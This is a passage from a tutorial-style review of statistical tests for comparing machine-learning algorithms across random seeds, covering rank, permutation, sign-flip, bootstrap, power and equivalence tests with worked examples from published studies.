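The Mann–Whitney test calculates the standard error of $\theta$ as if both algorithms had the same distribution. Suppose two equally large groups of runs have the same centre, but one varies so widely that nearly all its runs fall outside the other's range, half above and half below. With many runs, the true variance of the estimate is then 1.5 times the assumed variance. The test rejects in about 11 per cent of experiments, although the means and medians are equal and neither algorithm tends to beat the other.

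The Brunner–Munzel test corrects this in the way that Welch's t-test corrects the ordinary t-test. For each run, the researcher calculates the share of the other group's runs that it beats. If these shares have sample variances $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$, the estimated variance of $\theta$ is

$$\frac{s_X^2}{n_X} + \frac{s_Y^2}{n_Y}.$$

The test divides the estimate of $\theta - 1/2$ by the square root of this variance and compares the result with a t-distribution with degrees of freedom like those in Welch's test.

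In *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022) simulated both tests on normally distributed scores with equal means, so every rejection was a false positive. The Brunner–Munzel figures use slightly reduced degrees of freedom, which worked best in their simulations.

| Steadier group | More variable group | Ratio of standard deviations | Mann–Whitney | Brunner–Munzel |
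|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 scores | 7 scores | 3 | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 scores | 7 scores | 5 | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| 30 scores | 30 scores | 5 | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| 30 scores | 15 scores | 5 | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| 75 scores | 15 scores | 5 | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| 15 scores | 75 scores | 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The Mann–Whitney test has the same weakness as the pooled t-test when group sizes differ, and larger samples do not fix this. Taking logarithms does not help either, because it leaves the ranks unchanged. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* likewise warns that a difference in spread alone can produce a small p-value, and mentions the Brunner–Munzel test as an alternative.

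Two of C's six runs beat none of B's, and the other four beat all of them, so each run of B beats exactly a third of C's. The standard error of $\theta$ is 0.21, compared with 0.17 under Mann–Whitney's assumption, and p = 0.47. The simplest 95 per cent interval runs from 0.12 to 1.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Oku describes a version calculated on the logit scale, $\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1. It gives 0.24 to 0.93, so six runs don't show which algorithm would usually win.

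The formula does not work for comparing A with B, because every run of B beats every run of A, so the shares do not vary and the standard error is zero. Oku mentions a published workaround that substitutes small positive variances. For these scores, it would give a p-value below one in a million, although a permutation test on twelve runs cannot give one below 0.002. For groups smaller than about ten, Oku recommends a permutation version of the test, because the ordinary version tends to reject too often. Oku also describes a newer rank test, $C^2$, which controls false positives better but needs at least 15 observations in each group.

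### Permutation tests

A permutation test builds its reference distribution by shuffling the labels that identify which algorithm produced each score and recalculating a statistic, such as the difference between the means, after every shuffle. The p-value is the share of all possible relabellings, including the original, that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

A permutation test is exact at any sample size if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Scores from independent runs of two algorithms are exchangeable if both algorithms have the same score distribution. Chung and Romano (2013) explain in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* that equal means are not enough. If A's scores vary little and C's vary a lot, shuffling puts some of C's extreme scores into A's group, where they would never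 occur.

Their formulas show what goes wrong. When the true means are equal and the groups are large, the two relevant variances of the difference between the means are

$$\text{true variance} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{n_C}, \qquad \text{variance after shuffling} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_C} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{n_A} .$$

The variance of the difference in means is the sum of each algorithm's variance divided by its own number of runs. Shuffling the results between algorithms in effect divides each variance by the other algorithm's number of runs. The two sums are equal if the groups are equally large or the variances are equal. Suppose A had 12 runs and C had six, with true variances of 2 and 201.6. The true standard deviation of the difference would be 5.8 points, but the shuffled differences would have a standard deviation of only 4.1. By the normal approximation, a test at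 the 5 per cent level would then reject in about 16 per cent of experiments with equal means. If C had the 12 runs and A had six, it would reject in less than 1 per cent.

Chung and Romano also point out that when the rejection rate is too high, the test may report that an algorithm is significantly better even though its true mean is slightly lower. Permuting the difference between medians is worse, because even equal group sizes do not ensure the correct rejection rate.

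Chung and Romano's remedy is a studentized statistic, which for means is Welch's $t$. The researcher recalculates its standard error after every shuffle, because shuffling changes the variances as well as the difference. In large samples, the shuffled values of $t$ then follow the same distribution as the real $t$ would if the means were equal. The test remains exact when the two distributions are identical and becomes approximately valid when only the means are equal. They also extend the method to any number of groups.

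*Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of these methods, found in a simulation with varying relative group sizes that the unstudentized test rejected too often, while the studentized test rejected at about the correct rate. Some error remains in small samples. When Nowak and colleagues permuted the Brunner–Munzel statistic with one group's standard deviation three times the other's, the false-positive rate was 5.5 per cent with seven scores in each group, and 6.4 per cent with ten scores in the less variable group and seven in the other.

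### The smallest possible p-value

Permutation and exact rank tests have a limited set of possible p-values. With three runs per algorithm, the six runs can be divided between the two algorithms in only 20 ways. Even if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other, the mirror-image division is equally extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, and no result can be significant at the 0.05 level.

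For matched seeds, the corresponding method is the sign-flip test, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied to eight paired differences. With $n$ seeds there are $2^n$ sign combinations, so the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$.

| Runs per algorithm | Independent groups: Mann–Whitney or permutation test | Matched seeds: sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
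| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

*Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* gives a general limit for the Mann–Whitney test, which cannot reach significance at 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total. Comparing three algorithms pairwise with a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0167, which raises the minimum to five runs per algorithm for Mann–Whitney and seven for a paired test on matched seeds.

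### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap treats the observed runs as the whole distribution. To compare two algorithms, the researcher draws $n$ scores at random with replacement from each group, records the difference between the means, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form an interval, and the test rejects equal means if the interval excludes zero.

Percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow with few runs because resampling from $n$ scores shrinks the variance by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, and because the percentiles do not account for the uncertainty in that variance, as a t-distribution would. With normal scores and equal variances, a rough calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 12 per cent for five runs per group, 8 per cent for ten and 5.5 per cent for fifty.

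A bootstrap interval for C minus B would run from roughly −5 to 15 points. Welch's t-test, uncorrected for the other pairs, gives −10 to 20 points. Bootstrap intervals are more reliable when they combine runs from many tasks.

### Six tests on simulated and real scores

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests for two algorithms: the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test, Mann–Whitney, a t-test on ranks, the bootstrap and the unstudentized permutation test. They drew scores from normal, log-normal and bimodal distributions, with standard deviations that were either equal or differed by a factor of two. They repeated the comparison a thousand times for each case, using a 0.05 threshold.

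When both algorithms had the same distribution, the bootstrap had a high false-positive rate unless each group had more than 40 runs. The permutation test and the t-test on ranks rejected too often with fewer than five runs per group. Doubling one algorithm's standard deviation made little difference for normal scores, but for bimodal scores it raised the false-positive rates of both rank tests above 10 per cent at every sample size. This agrees with the limit of 11 per cent for Mann–Whitney, because doubling the standard deviation moves two narrow, equally large humps twice as far apart, which puts nearly all of that algorithm's runs outside the other's range.

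The tests of means gave too many false positives when scores were skewed. With two log-normal distributions, one twice as spread out as the other, their false-positive rates were about 7 per cent even with more than 50 runs. The rank tests stayed at or below 5 per cent once groups had more than ten runs. When a normal distribution was compared with a log-normal one that had twice its standard deviation, the tests of means had a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent. Welch's test was always slightly better than the ordinary t-test.

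The rank tests did worst when one distribution was symmetric and the other skewed, and their rejection rate rose with the number of runs. Colas and colleagues had set the medians equal, but the null hypothesis of Mann–Whitney is $\theta = 1/2$. If a log-normal and a normal distribution have the same median, the long right tail of the log-normal gives it more than half of the wins. The test was therefore correct to reject, and more runs made rejection more likely. These rejections are errors only if the researcher reports them as differences between medians.

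Colas and colleagues also trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin-Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), 192 times each on Half-Cheetah, for two million steps per run. The standard deviations were 1,313 points for SAC and 1,508 for TD3. They shifted both sets of scores to a common centre and drew small samples from them. Only the t-test on ranks showed a slight rise in false positives. These real scores inflated false positives much less than the most difficult simulated ones did, but they came from only one task and differed modestly in spread.

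The paper's tables show large differences in power between the six tests when scores are not normal, although its text describes their power as similar. For two log-normal distributions with equal standard deviations and centres one standard deviation apart, Mann–Whitney had 77 per cent power and Welch's t-test 65 per cent with ten runs per group. For bimodal scores with one standard deviation doubled, Mann–Whitney had 63 per cent power and Welch's t-test 86 per cent with 20 runs. A rank test can therefore be a good choice for skewed scores if the algorithms' score distributions differ only by a shift.

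Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test with a threshold below 0.05, such as 0.01. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per group and the permutation test with fewer than ten. The advice about the bootstrap is well supported, but the advice about permutation tests probably reflects a fault in the implementation. With two runs per group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, so the test should never reject at the 0.05 threshold, yet in the published power table it rejects in about 30 per cent of experiments. The program may have counted relabellings that equalled the observed difference as smaller. When the distributions are identical, a correctly calculated permutation test has a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent at that threshold, for any number of runs. The studentized version would have been a fairer candidate for groups with unequal spread, but the study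 included neither it nor the Brunner–Munzel test.

### Sign-flip tests on seven shared seeds

Nath, D'Souza and colleagues used the sign-flip test in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (October 2026), a study of lifelong learning, where an agent learns a sequence of tasks and tries to reuse what it learned earlier. Their method, AMSC, stores a policy for each finished task and combines policies from similar tasks. They trained AMSC and its competitors on the same seven seeds, calculated one score per seed, and tested the mean difference over all 128 sign combinations. The smallest possible p-value was 2/128 = 0.0156.

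AMSC's average learning-curve score on a sequence of 28 decision tasks was compared with those of 14 alternatives. Eleven comparisons gave the smallest p-value possible with seven seeds, because AMSC scored higher on every seed. Training from scratch and a method called MOSAIC were both among these eleven, so their p-values were the same. Only the intervals show that AMSC's advantage was much larger over training from scratch (0.69 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) than over MOSAIC (0.08 to 0.17).

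Nath and colleagues state that they did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for 14 comparisons would raise the smallest possible p-value from 0.0156 to 0.22, so no comparison could have been significant, however large the advantage. Significance would be possible only with at least ten seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* corrected its sign-flip tests using Holm's method, first within seven families of tests and then across all 290 tests.

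The intervals in the lifelong-learning study come from a bootstrap of seven differences, so they are probably too narrow. On a sequence of ten robot tasks, the interval for AMSC's advantage over training from scratch was 0.02 to 0.12, which excludes zero, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.062.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* states that the sign-flip test requires either exchangeable scores within each pair or independent differences that are symmetric about zero, and that equal means are not enough. Suppose that on each seed a new method has a 5/6 chance of beating the old one by 1 point, and otherwise fails and loses by 5. The true mean difference is zero, but with seven seeds there is a 28 per cent chance that no failure occurs, and the test then gives p = 0.0156 in favour of the new method.

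### A protocol that cannot find an improvement

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a protocol for judging gains of one or two percentage points from a few matched seeds. Researchers train the old and new versions on each seed and analyse the differences with a sign-flip test and a BCa bootstrap interval, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. They claim an improvement only if the whole interval lies above zero and the test's p-value is below 0.05.

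Du tested it with three seeds on two image-classification tasks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N (a version with noisy labels), and on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic. The changes were label smoothing, which makes the training targets less absolute, and label smoothing with a further modification. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | Change | Mean gain | Bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p | Welch's t-test p |
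|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing and stronger image alteration | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N | label smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N | smoothing and stronger image alteration | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News | label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
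| AG News | smoothing and word dropout | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

The protocol never found a significant improvement because it could not have done so with three seeds. The smallest exact p-value is 0.25 (the values of 0.24 come from sampling the signs at random), so even a gain of 50 points would not have been significant. Du presents the lack of significant results as useful caution. The protocol needs at least six seeds to detect any gain, since the smallest p-value with five is 0.0625, although Du expects it to detect moderate gains with five or more.

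The experiment does not show that Welch's t-test was too optimistic on AG News either. Du included a control in which the old and new versions were identical, but trained both with the same seed each time. The differences were therefore exactly zero, so the control cannot measure how often any test gives a false positive. Using separate seeds for the two versions would have made that possible.

The bootstrap interval would be a poor criterion on its own. If all three differences have the same sign, every resampled average has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero. When there is no real difference and either sign is equally likely, this happens in a quarter of experiments. A paired t-test can reach 0.05 with three seeds, but only because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check this.

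## How many seeds are needed, and what a non-significant result shows

Du's protocol could not have detected an improvement of any size with three seeds. Welch's t-test can, but with few runs it misses most differences of ordinary size. Researchers can estimate this risk before training if they know roughly how much runs vary and how large a difference would matter to them.

### Runs per algorithm

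Power depends on how large the difference is compared with the spread between runs. The standardised difference is

$$d = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. If the two algorithms have different variances, $\sigma^2$ is their average. For two groups of $n$ runs with roughly normal scores, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level has 80 per cent power when

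$$n \approx \frac{2(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen in 80 per cent of experiments, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total. The standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, so setting the true difference equal to $2.80\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. When $\sigma$ is estimated from the runs, the test uses the t-distribution, which adds one or two runs.

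Comparing three or more algorithms requires still more runs, because each pair must meet a stricter threshold. The table gives the number of runs per algorithm needed for 80 per cent power to detect a difference between one particular pair, assuming equal variances. The last two columns use the Games–Howell procedure.

| Standardised difference | Two algorithms | Three algorithms | Five algorithms |
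|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 83 | 104 |
| 1 | 17 | 22 | 28 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Raising power from 80 to 90 per cent takes about a third more runs. The probability of detecting every real difference among several algorithms is lower than the power for any one pair.

In the worked example, six runs were too few to show whether C is better than A late in training. If the sample means and variances were the true ones, the Games–Howell procedure would need 24 runs of C for 80 per cent power to detect the 10-point gap between them. A could stay at six runs, because almost all the uncertainty comes from C. Detecting the 5-point gap between C and B would take about 86 runs of C.

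In their 2019 comparison of tests, Colas and colleagues give different figures: about 100 runs for a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one, and 5 to 10 for two. These are just the sample sizes they simulated. With normal scores and a difference of half a standard deviation, Welch's t-test had 69 per cent power at 50 runs and 94 per cent at 100, which fits a requirement of 64. For a difference of one standard deviation, power was 55 per cent at 10 runs and 86 per cent at 20. For two, it was 77 per cent at 5 runs and 99 per cent at 10.

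The shape of the distribution affected power less than might be expected. With 20 runs and a difference of one standard deviation, Welch's t-test had between 84 and 97 per cent power in every combination of distributions tested. Some of the skewed combinations also gave too many false positives, however.

In their comparison of two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, the means differed by 0.93 standard deviations. According to the text, tests of means need 10 to 15 runs to detect this difference and rank tests need 15 to 20, but the formula gives about 20 for a test of means. The table's column headings are probably in the wrong order, which would explain the discrepancy. The column headed "t-test" shows zero power with two and three runs, as expected for a Mann–Whitney test but not for a t-test. With the headings rearranged, tests of means have 78 per cent power at 15 runs and 84 per cent at 20,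 and rank tests need only 10 to 15 runs.

### Pilot runs

The formula requires $\sigma$, which researchers usually estimate from a few preliminary runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, introduced many reinforcement-learning researchers to this procedure. They compared two versions of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient on HalfCheetah. In the first five runs of each, the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990 points, and the means differed by 1,382 points. They calculated that ten runs per version would give about 80 per cent power to detect a difference of that size. With ten runs each, Welch's t-test gave p = 0.0037.

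Their power figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have had about 69 per cent power with ten runs, and would have needed 13 runs to reach 80 per cent.

Planning for the difference seen in the pilot is also risky. With five runs per version, the 95 per cent interval for that difference is about −360 to 3,130 points, so the true difference could easily be half as large, which would require four times as many runs. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would affect a decision and to use the pilot only to estimate the variance.

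The variance estimate is noisy too. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the true standard deviation is 1 and the difference is 0.9, and their one-sided calculation gives 17 runs. If a five-run pilot gave estimates of 0.6 for both standard deviations, the same calculation would give 7 runs, and the real power would be only about 48 per cent. About 6 per cent of such pilots would give a pooled estimate that low.

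"How Many Random Seeds?" recommends at least 20 pilot runs per algorithm, and then more runs than the power calculation gives. Twenty runs estimate the standard deviation to within about 30 per cent either way. But a pilot of that size takes more runs than the whole experiment would need if the difference were one standard deviation. The advice suits tasks that need little compute, or groups who can reuse the estimate across many later studies.

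### Comparisons with three seeds

With three runs per algorithm, a two-sided t-test has 80 per cent power only if the difference is at least 3.1 standard deviations. Some differences in machine learning are that large, especially in language model training, where the loss varies little between runs.

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that uses separate computations to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and to store information for later tokens. They trained this model, a standard model and two control designs at 131 million parameters, with three seeds each. The new design's loss was 0.0495 lower than the standard model's, and 0.0153 and 0.0161 lower than the two controls'.

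The published t-statistics imply a standard deviation between runs of about 0.003, so even the smallest gap was more than five standard deviations. One-sided Welch tests gave p-values of 0.0022 or less. The largest is still only 0.013 after doubling it for a two-sided test and tripling it to correct for the three comparisons. Three seeds were therefore enough here. However, Monea and colleagues repeated the training only at this model size, and their results for models of up to 1.7 billion parameters come from single runs.

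Other studies replace the significance test with a rule of thumb. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained networks to compress the outlines of inkjet droplets into a few coordinates. They trained each version with three seeds and called a difference significant if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation. At exactly that threshold, the t-statistic is

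$$t = \frac{2s_p}{s_p\sqrt{2/3}} = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.45.$$

With 4 degrees of freedom, this gives p = 0.07. If one version accounted for nearly all the variation, Welch's test would have only 2 degrees of freedom and p would be 0.13. The rule is therefore somewhat more lenient than the usual 0.05, which would require 2.27 pooled standard deviations when the variances are equal. The corresponding p-value also depends on the number of runs; with ten per version, a gap of two standard deviations gives p = 0.0003.

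The leniency does not affect the main finding, where the gap was 13 pooled standard deviations. The non-significant differences are a bigger concern. For example, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that two coordinates work as well as five for predicting a droplet's shape from the printer's settings. The scores were 0.878 and 0.868 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, but Welch's 95 per cent interval for the difference is about −0.05 to 0.07. They acknowledge that three seeds can establish "the absence of a *large* effect, not the absence of an effect".

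### Five seeds, then fifteen

Researchers sometimes respond to a non-significant result by running a larger study. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) developed a way to train vision models on automatically generated scenes, using a search program to choose scenes on which the model performs poorly. In one task, the model estimated the direction each point on a surface faces. A run's score was the largest error, in degrees, that an extensive search found.

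With five seeds, the new method averaged 27 degrees, and the four baselines averaged between 37 and 51. Three of the four comparisons were not significant, with p-values of 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15 on the Mann–Whitney test. Four runs of the new method scored between 19 and 28 degrees, but the fifth scored 44, worse than many of the baseline runs.

Nugent and Deng then estimated the power of their test by simulation. They rescaled each method's five scores to a common average, drew new samples from them with replacement, and multiplied the baseline's scores by 1.5. The Mann–Whitney test detected this difference in 33 per cent of simulated experiments with five seeds, 69 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with fifteen. These figures are rough because resampling takes the one failure in five as the true failure rate.

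They repeated the comparison with fifteen seeds. The average was again 27 degrees, and two runs had errors above 40 degrees. All four comparisons were now significant, with p = 0.002 or less. They ran the second study because the first had failed, so the method had two chances to succeed. Doubling the p-values to allow for this gives at most 0.004, so all four comparisons remain significant.

Nugent and Deng calculated power for an assumed 1.5-fold difference. Many researchers instead calculate it for the difference they observed, which gives no information beyond the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50 per cent, and results with larger p-values have less.

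### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Two planned tests cause little trouble if the analysis accounts for both. False positives become much more likely when a researcher keeps adding seeds, repeats the test each time and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. Each test is another chance for a false positive, and because the researcher stops at the first significant result, no further seeds can correct it.

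Suppose two algorithms are equally good and a researcher tests them after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs each. The chance of at least one significant result is about 14 per cent. It rises to about 19 per cent with ten equally spaced tests, and approaches 100 per cent as the number of tests grows without limit. It rises more slowly than it would with independent tests because each test reuses the earlier runs.

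A researcher can still stop early without raising the false-positive rate by fixing the number of looks at the data beforehand and using a stricter significance threshold at each. For five looks and an overall rate of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction gives a threshold of 0.01 per look. A threshold of about 0.016 is enough if the calculation accounts for each look including the data from earlier ones.

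AdaStop, which Mathieu and colleagues published in 2023, automates this for two or more reinforcement-learning algorithms. The user chooses how many runs to add at each stage and the maximum number of stages. After each stage, a permutation test compares the algorithms, with thresholds that keep the chance of any false positive across all pairs and stages within 5 per cent. Once the test finds a difference between two algorithms, it stops comparing them, so clear differences need few runs. If it has found no difference between a pair by the last stage, the procedure stops without declaring one.

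Sigaud's course slides, *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, summarise AdaStop as adding one seed at a time until the difference is confirmed. Repeating an ordinary test at 0.05 after each new seed would cause the inflated false positive rate that AdaStop prevents. For studies of a fixed size, Sigaud suggests at least 15 seeds, which by the formula is enough to detect a difference of slightly more than one standard deviation between two algorithms.

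Even when the error rate is correct, early stopping makes the estimated difference too large on average, because experiments tend to stop when the observed difference happens to be large.

### Testing for equivalence

After a non-significant result, a confidence interval shows which differences remain plausible. In an equivalence test, similarity is the claim that needs evidence. Bapoo and Nyirenda called two of their algorithms similar on the basis of p = 0.951, but they would have needed an equivalence test to support that claim.

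The method comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that the body absorbs a generic drug about as well as the original. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least this large in one direction or the other. Two one-sided tests (together known as TOST) examine the two directions:

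$$t_{-} = \frac{(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_{+} = \frac{(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) - \delta}{\text{SE}} .$$

SE is Welch's standard error. The algorithms are equivalent within the margin, at the 0.05 level, if $t_{-}$ is above the one-sided 5 per cent critical value and $t_{+}$ is below its negative. The two tests need no correction because both must succeed. If the true difference lies outside the margin, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting that one is at most 5 per cent. The same reasoning covers a single claim that all pairs among several algorithms are equivalent, but separate claims about individual pairs need a correction.

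Equivalently, the researcher can calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The level is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the two one-sided tests each leave out 5 per cent, at opposite ends.

In the worked example, B beats A by 5 points late in training, and C beats B by 5 points. Suppose the equivalence margin is 10 points. The 90 per cent interval for B minus A is 3.5 to 6.5, so A and B are equivalent within the margin, even though their difference is significant. The interval for C minus B is −6.7 to 16.7, so that comparison shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Only more runs of C can settle it.

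The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two algorithms are equivalent within a wide enough one. Monea and colleagues also found their two control designs equivalent within a margin of 0.01 in loss (p = 0.003), again with three seeds. They don't say when they chose the margin, and they defend it by comparing it with gaps seen in the same experiment. The timing probably made no difference here, because the published figures imply that the test would also have passed with a margin of 0.005.

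### Two runs or twelve

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, worked out how many runs an equivalence test needs. For 80 per cent power when the algorithms have exactly the same true mean, the approximate number per algorithm is

$$n \approx \frac{2(z_{0.95} + z_{0.90})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{17.1\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} .$$

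The second term is $z_{0.90}$ because the interval could cross either end of the margin, and each crossing is allowed to happen in 10 per cent of experiments. Showing that two algorithms are equivalent within a margin therefore takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference as large as that margin.

They applied this to an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two methods of training an image classifier that can also recognise unfamiliar kinds of image. The score was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Each method had two runs, and the mean scores were 0.702 and 0.708. With a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test gave p = 0.33, and the 90 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043.

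That interval is almost four times as wide as the range the margin allows. With a standard deviation between runs of about 0.008 and two runs per method, even an observed difference of zero would normally fail the test. It could pass only if the runs of each method were unusually close together, which happened in about 3 per cent of simulations using the observed variance.

The study would have needed 12 runs per method for 80 per cent power even if the two methods were identical. If the true difference equalled the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would give only 36 per cent power, and reaching 80 per cent would take about 42. Halving the margin to 0.005 would raise the requirement for identical methods from 12 runs to 45.

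The figure of 12 is uncertain, as Knopov and Shvai stress, because it relies on a variance estimated from only two runs of each method. Assuming normal scores with equal variances, the data are compatible with a required number of runs anywhere from 4 to about 430. They support the conclusion that two runs were too few much more strongly than they support any particular replacement.

### Checks on real training runs

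Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers, trained the same way from different seeds. Accuracy averaged 49 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.36 percentage points and a long tail of poor runs, the worst 8 points below the median. They repeatedly drew two separate sets of runs from this collection, so the true difference was zero, and applied the equivalence test.

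With a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs per set and a predicted power of 83 per cent, while the actual power was 79 per cent. Wherever the predicted power was at least 20 per cent and each set had at least five runs, the prediction was within about 5 points of the actual rate. Below that range, the prediction could be far too low. In one case with five runs per set, it was 12 per cent and the actual rate was 38 per cent. When one set was shifted by exactly the margin, so that any pass was an error, the test passed at most 5.5 per cent of the time. The paper recommends at least five runs even when the formula gives fewer.

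They also used the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had trained from different seeds and then adapted to several tasks. The spread between runs varied greatly by task. According to the formula, showing equivalence within one percentage point takes five runs per method on SST-2, where the task is to judge whether film reviews are positive. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, it takes an impractical 636 runs per method, and even a five-point margin would take 27.

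The collections also include pairs of different methods. An equivalence test on ten matched seeds showed that the optimisers Adam and SGD were equivalent within one point of accuracy on the small classifiers. With only two or three of those seeds, 3 to 4 per cent of the possible selections would have passed the test. On MNLI, a larger test of the same kind as RTE, two learning rates differed by 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.52. As with A and B, the difference was real but smaller than the margin.

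When all runs use the same test set, researchers should enter only the observed variance between runs into the formula. Adding a term for the random choice of test questions would count variation that does not occur between these runs. On SST-2, this mistake would raise the number of runs required from 5 to 20.

Knopov and Shvai also used the thousand classifiers to simulate pilot studies of five runs per method. They used each pilot's variance in the formula and then drew fresh runs for the final test. The procedure aimed for 80 per cent power but achieved 66 per cent with the wider margin and 60 per cent with a margin of one point. About two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs in the final test, partly because ten pilot runs in total have a 60 per cent chance of missing the worst 5 per cent of seeds.

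Replacing the pilot variance with a more cautious estimate, its upper 80 per cent confidence bound, largely fixed this. For two groups of five, the bound is 1.74 times the pooled variance. Power rose to 80 per cent for the wider margin and 78 per cent for the narrower one, while the total number of runs, including the pilot, rose by about half. The same adjustment should help when planning to detect a difference, since that formula also depends on the variance.

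No adjustment to the variance can account for a kind of failure that did not occur in the pilot runs. If it does not occur in the final runs either, an equivalence test may pass even though the true means differ by more than the margin. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 runs without a failure.

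## Reporting a comparison across outcomes and tasks

The worked example compares three pairs of algorithms on two outcomes, overall and late-training performance, which makes six comparisons. The Games–Howell procedure limits the risk of any false positive to about 5 per cent across the three pairs for each outcome. With two outcomes, the combined risk could reach 10 per cent.

### A primary outcome or two corrected ones

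One remedy is to name a primary outcome before training starts. The researcher tests the main claim on that outcome alone, at the 0.05 level, and reports means and intervals for the other outcome without claiming significance. This works well when one outcome clearly matters more.

The researcher can also test the second outcome at the full 0.05 level, but only if the primary result is significant. If the primary null hypothesis is true, there can be no false positive on the second outcome without one on the primary outcome, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. If the primary null hypothesis is false, only the second test can produce a false positive, again at most 5 per cent of the time. The drawback is that testing stops if the primary result is not significant, however large the difference on the second outcome.

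Sture Holm's 1979 method, also used to correct the pairwise rank tests, treats both outcomes equally. The smaller of the two p-values is significant if it is at most 0.025, and in that case the larger is significant if it is at most 0.05.

In the worked example, Welch's ANOVA gave p = 0.0001 for the overall scores and p = 0.0007 for the late scores. Under Holm's method, the means differ significantly on both outcomes, because the smaller p-value is below 0.025 and the larger is below 0.05. The corrected p-values are 0.0002 and 0.0007. If the uncorrected p-values were 0.02 and 0.04, both results would be significant under Holm's method, but only the first would be under the Bonferroni correction, which compares both with 0.025. If they were 0.03 and 0.04, neither result would be significant under either method, because the smaller p-value is above 0.025.

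The method keeps the family-wise error rate within 5 per cent. If both null hypotheses are true, a false positive requires at least one p-value of 0.025 or less. Each p-value has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being that low, so the chance that at least one is adds up to at most 5 per cent. If only one null hypothesis is true, a false positive requires the p-value for that hypothesis to be 0.05 or less. Neither argument assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is necessary here because both scores come from the same runs.

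These corrected p-values support only the claim that the three means are not all equal. A simple way to support claims about pairs is to run the Games–Howell procedure at the 0.025 level on each outcome, which keeps the risk of any false positive across all six comparisons to about 5 per cent and provides intervals. The difference between A and B must then exceed 3.16 standard errors to be significant, instead of 2.74, so its interval is 15 per cent wider.

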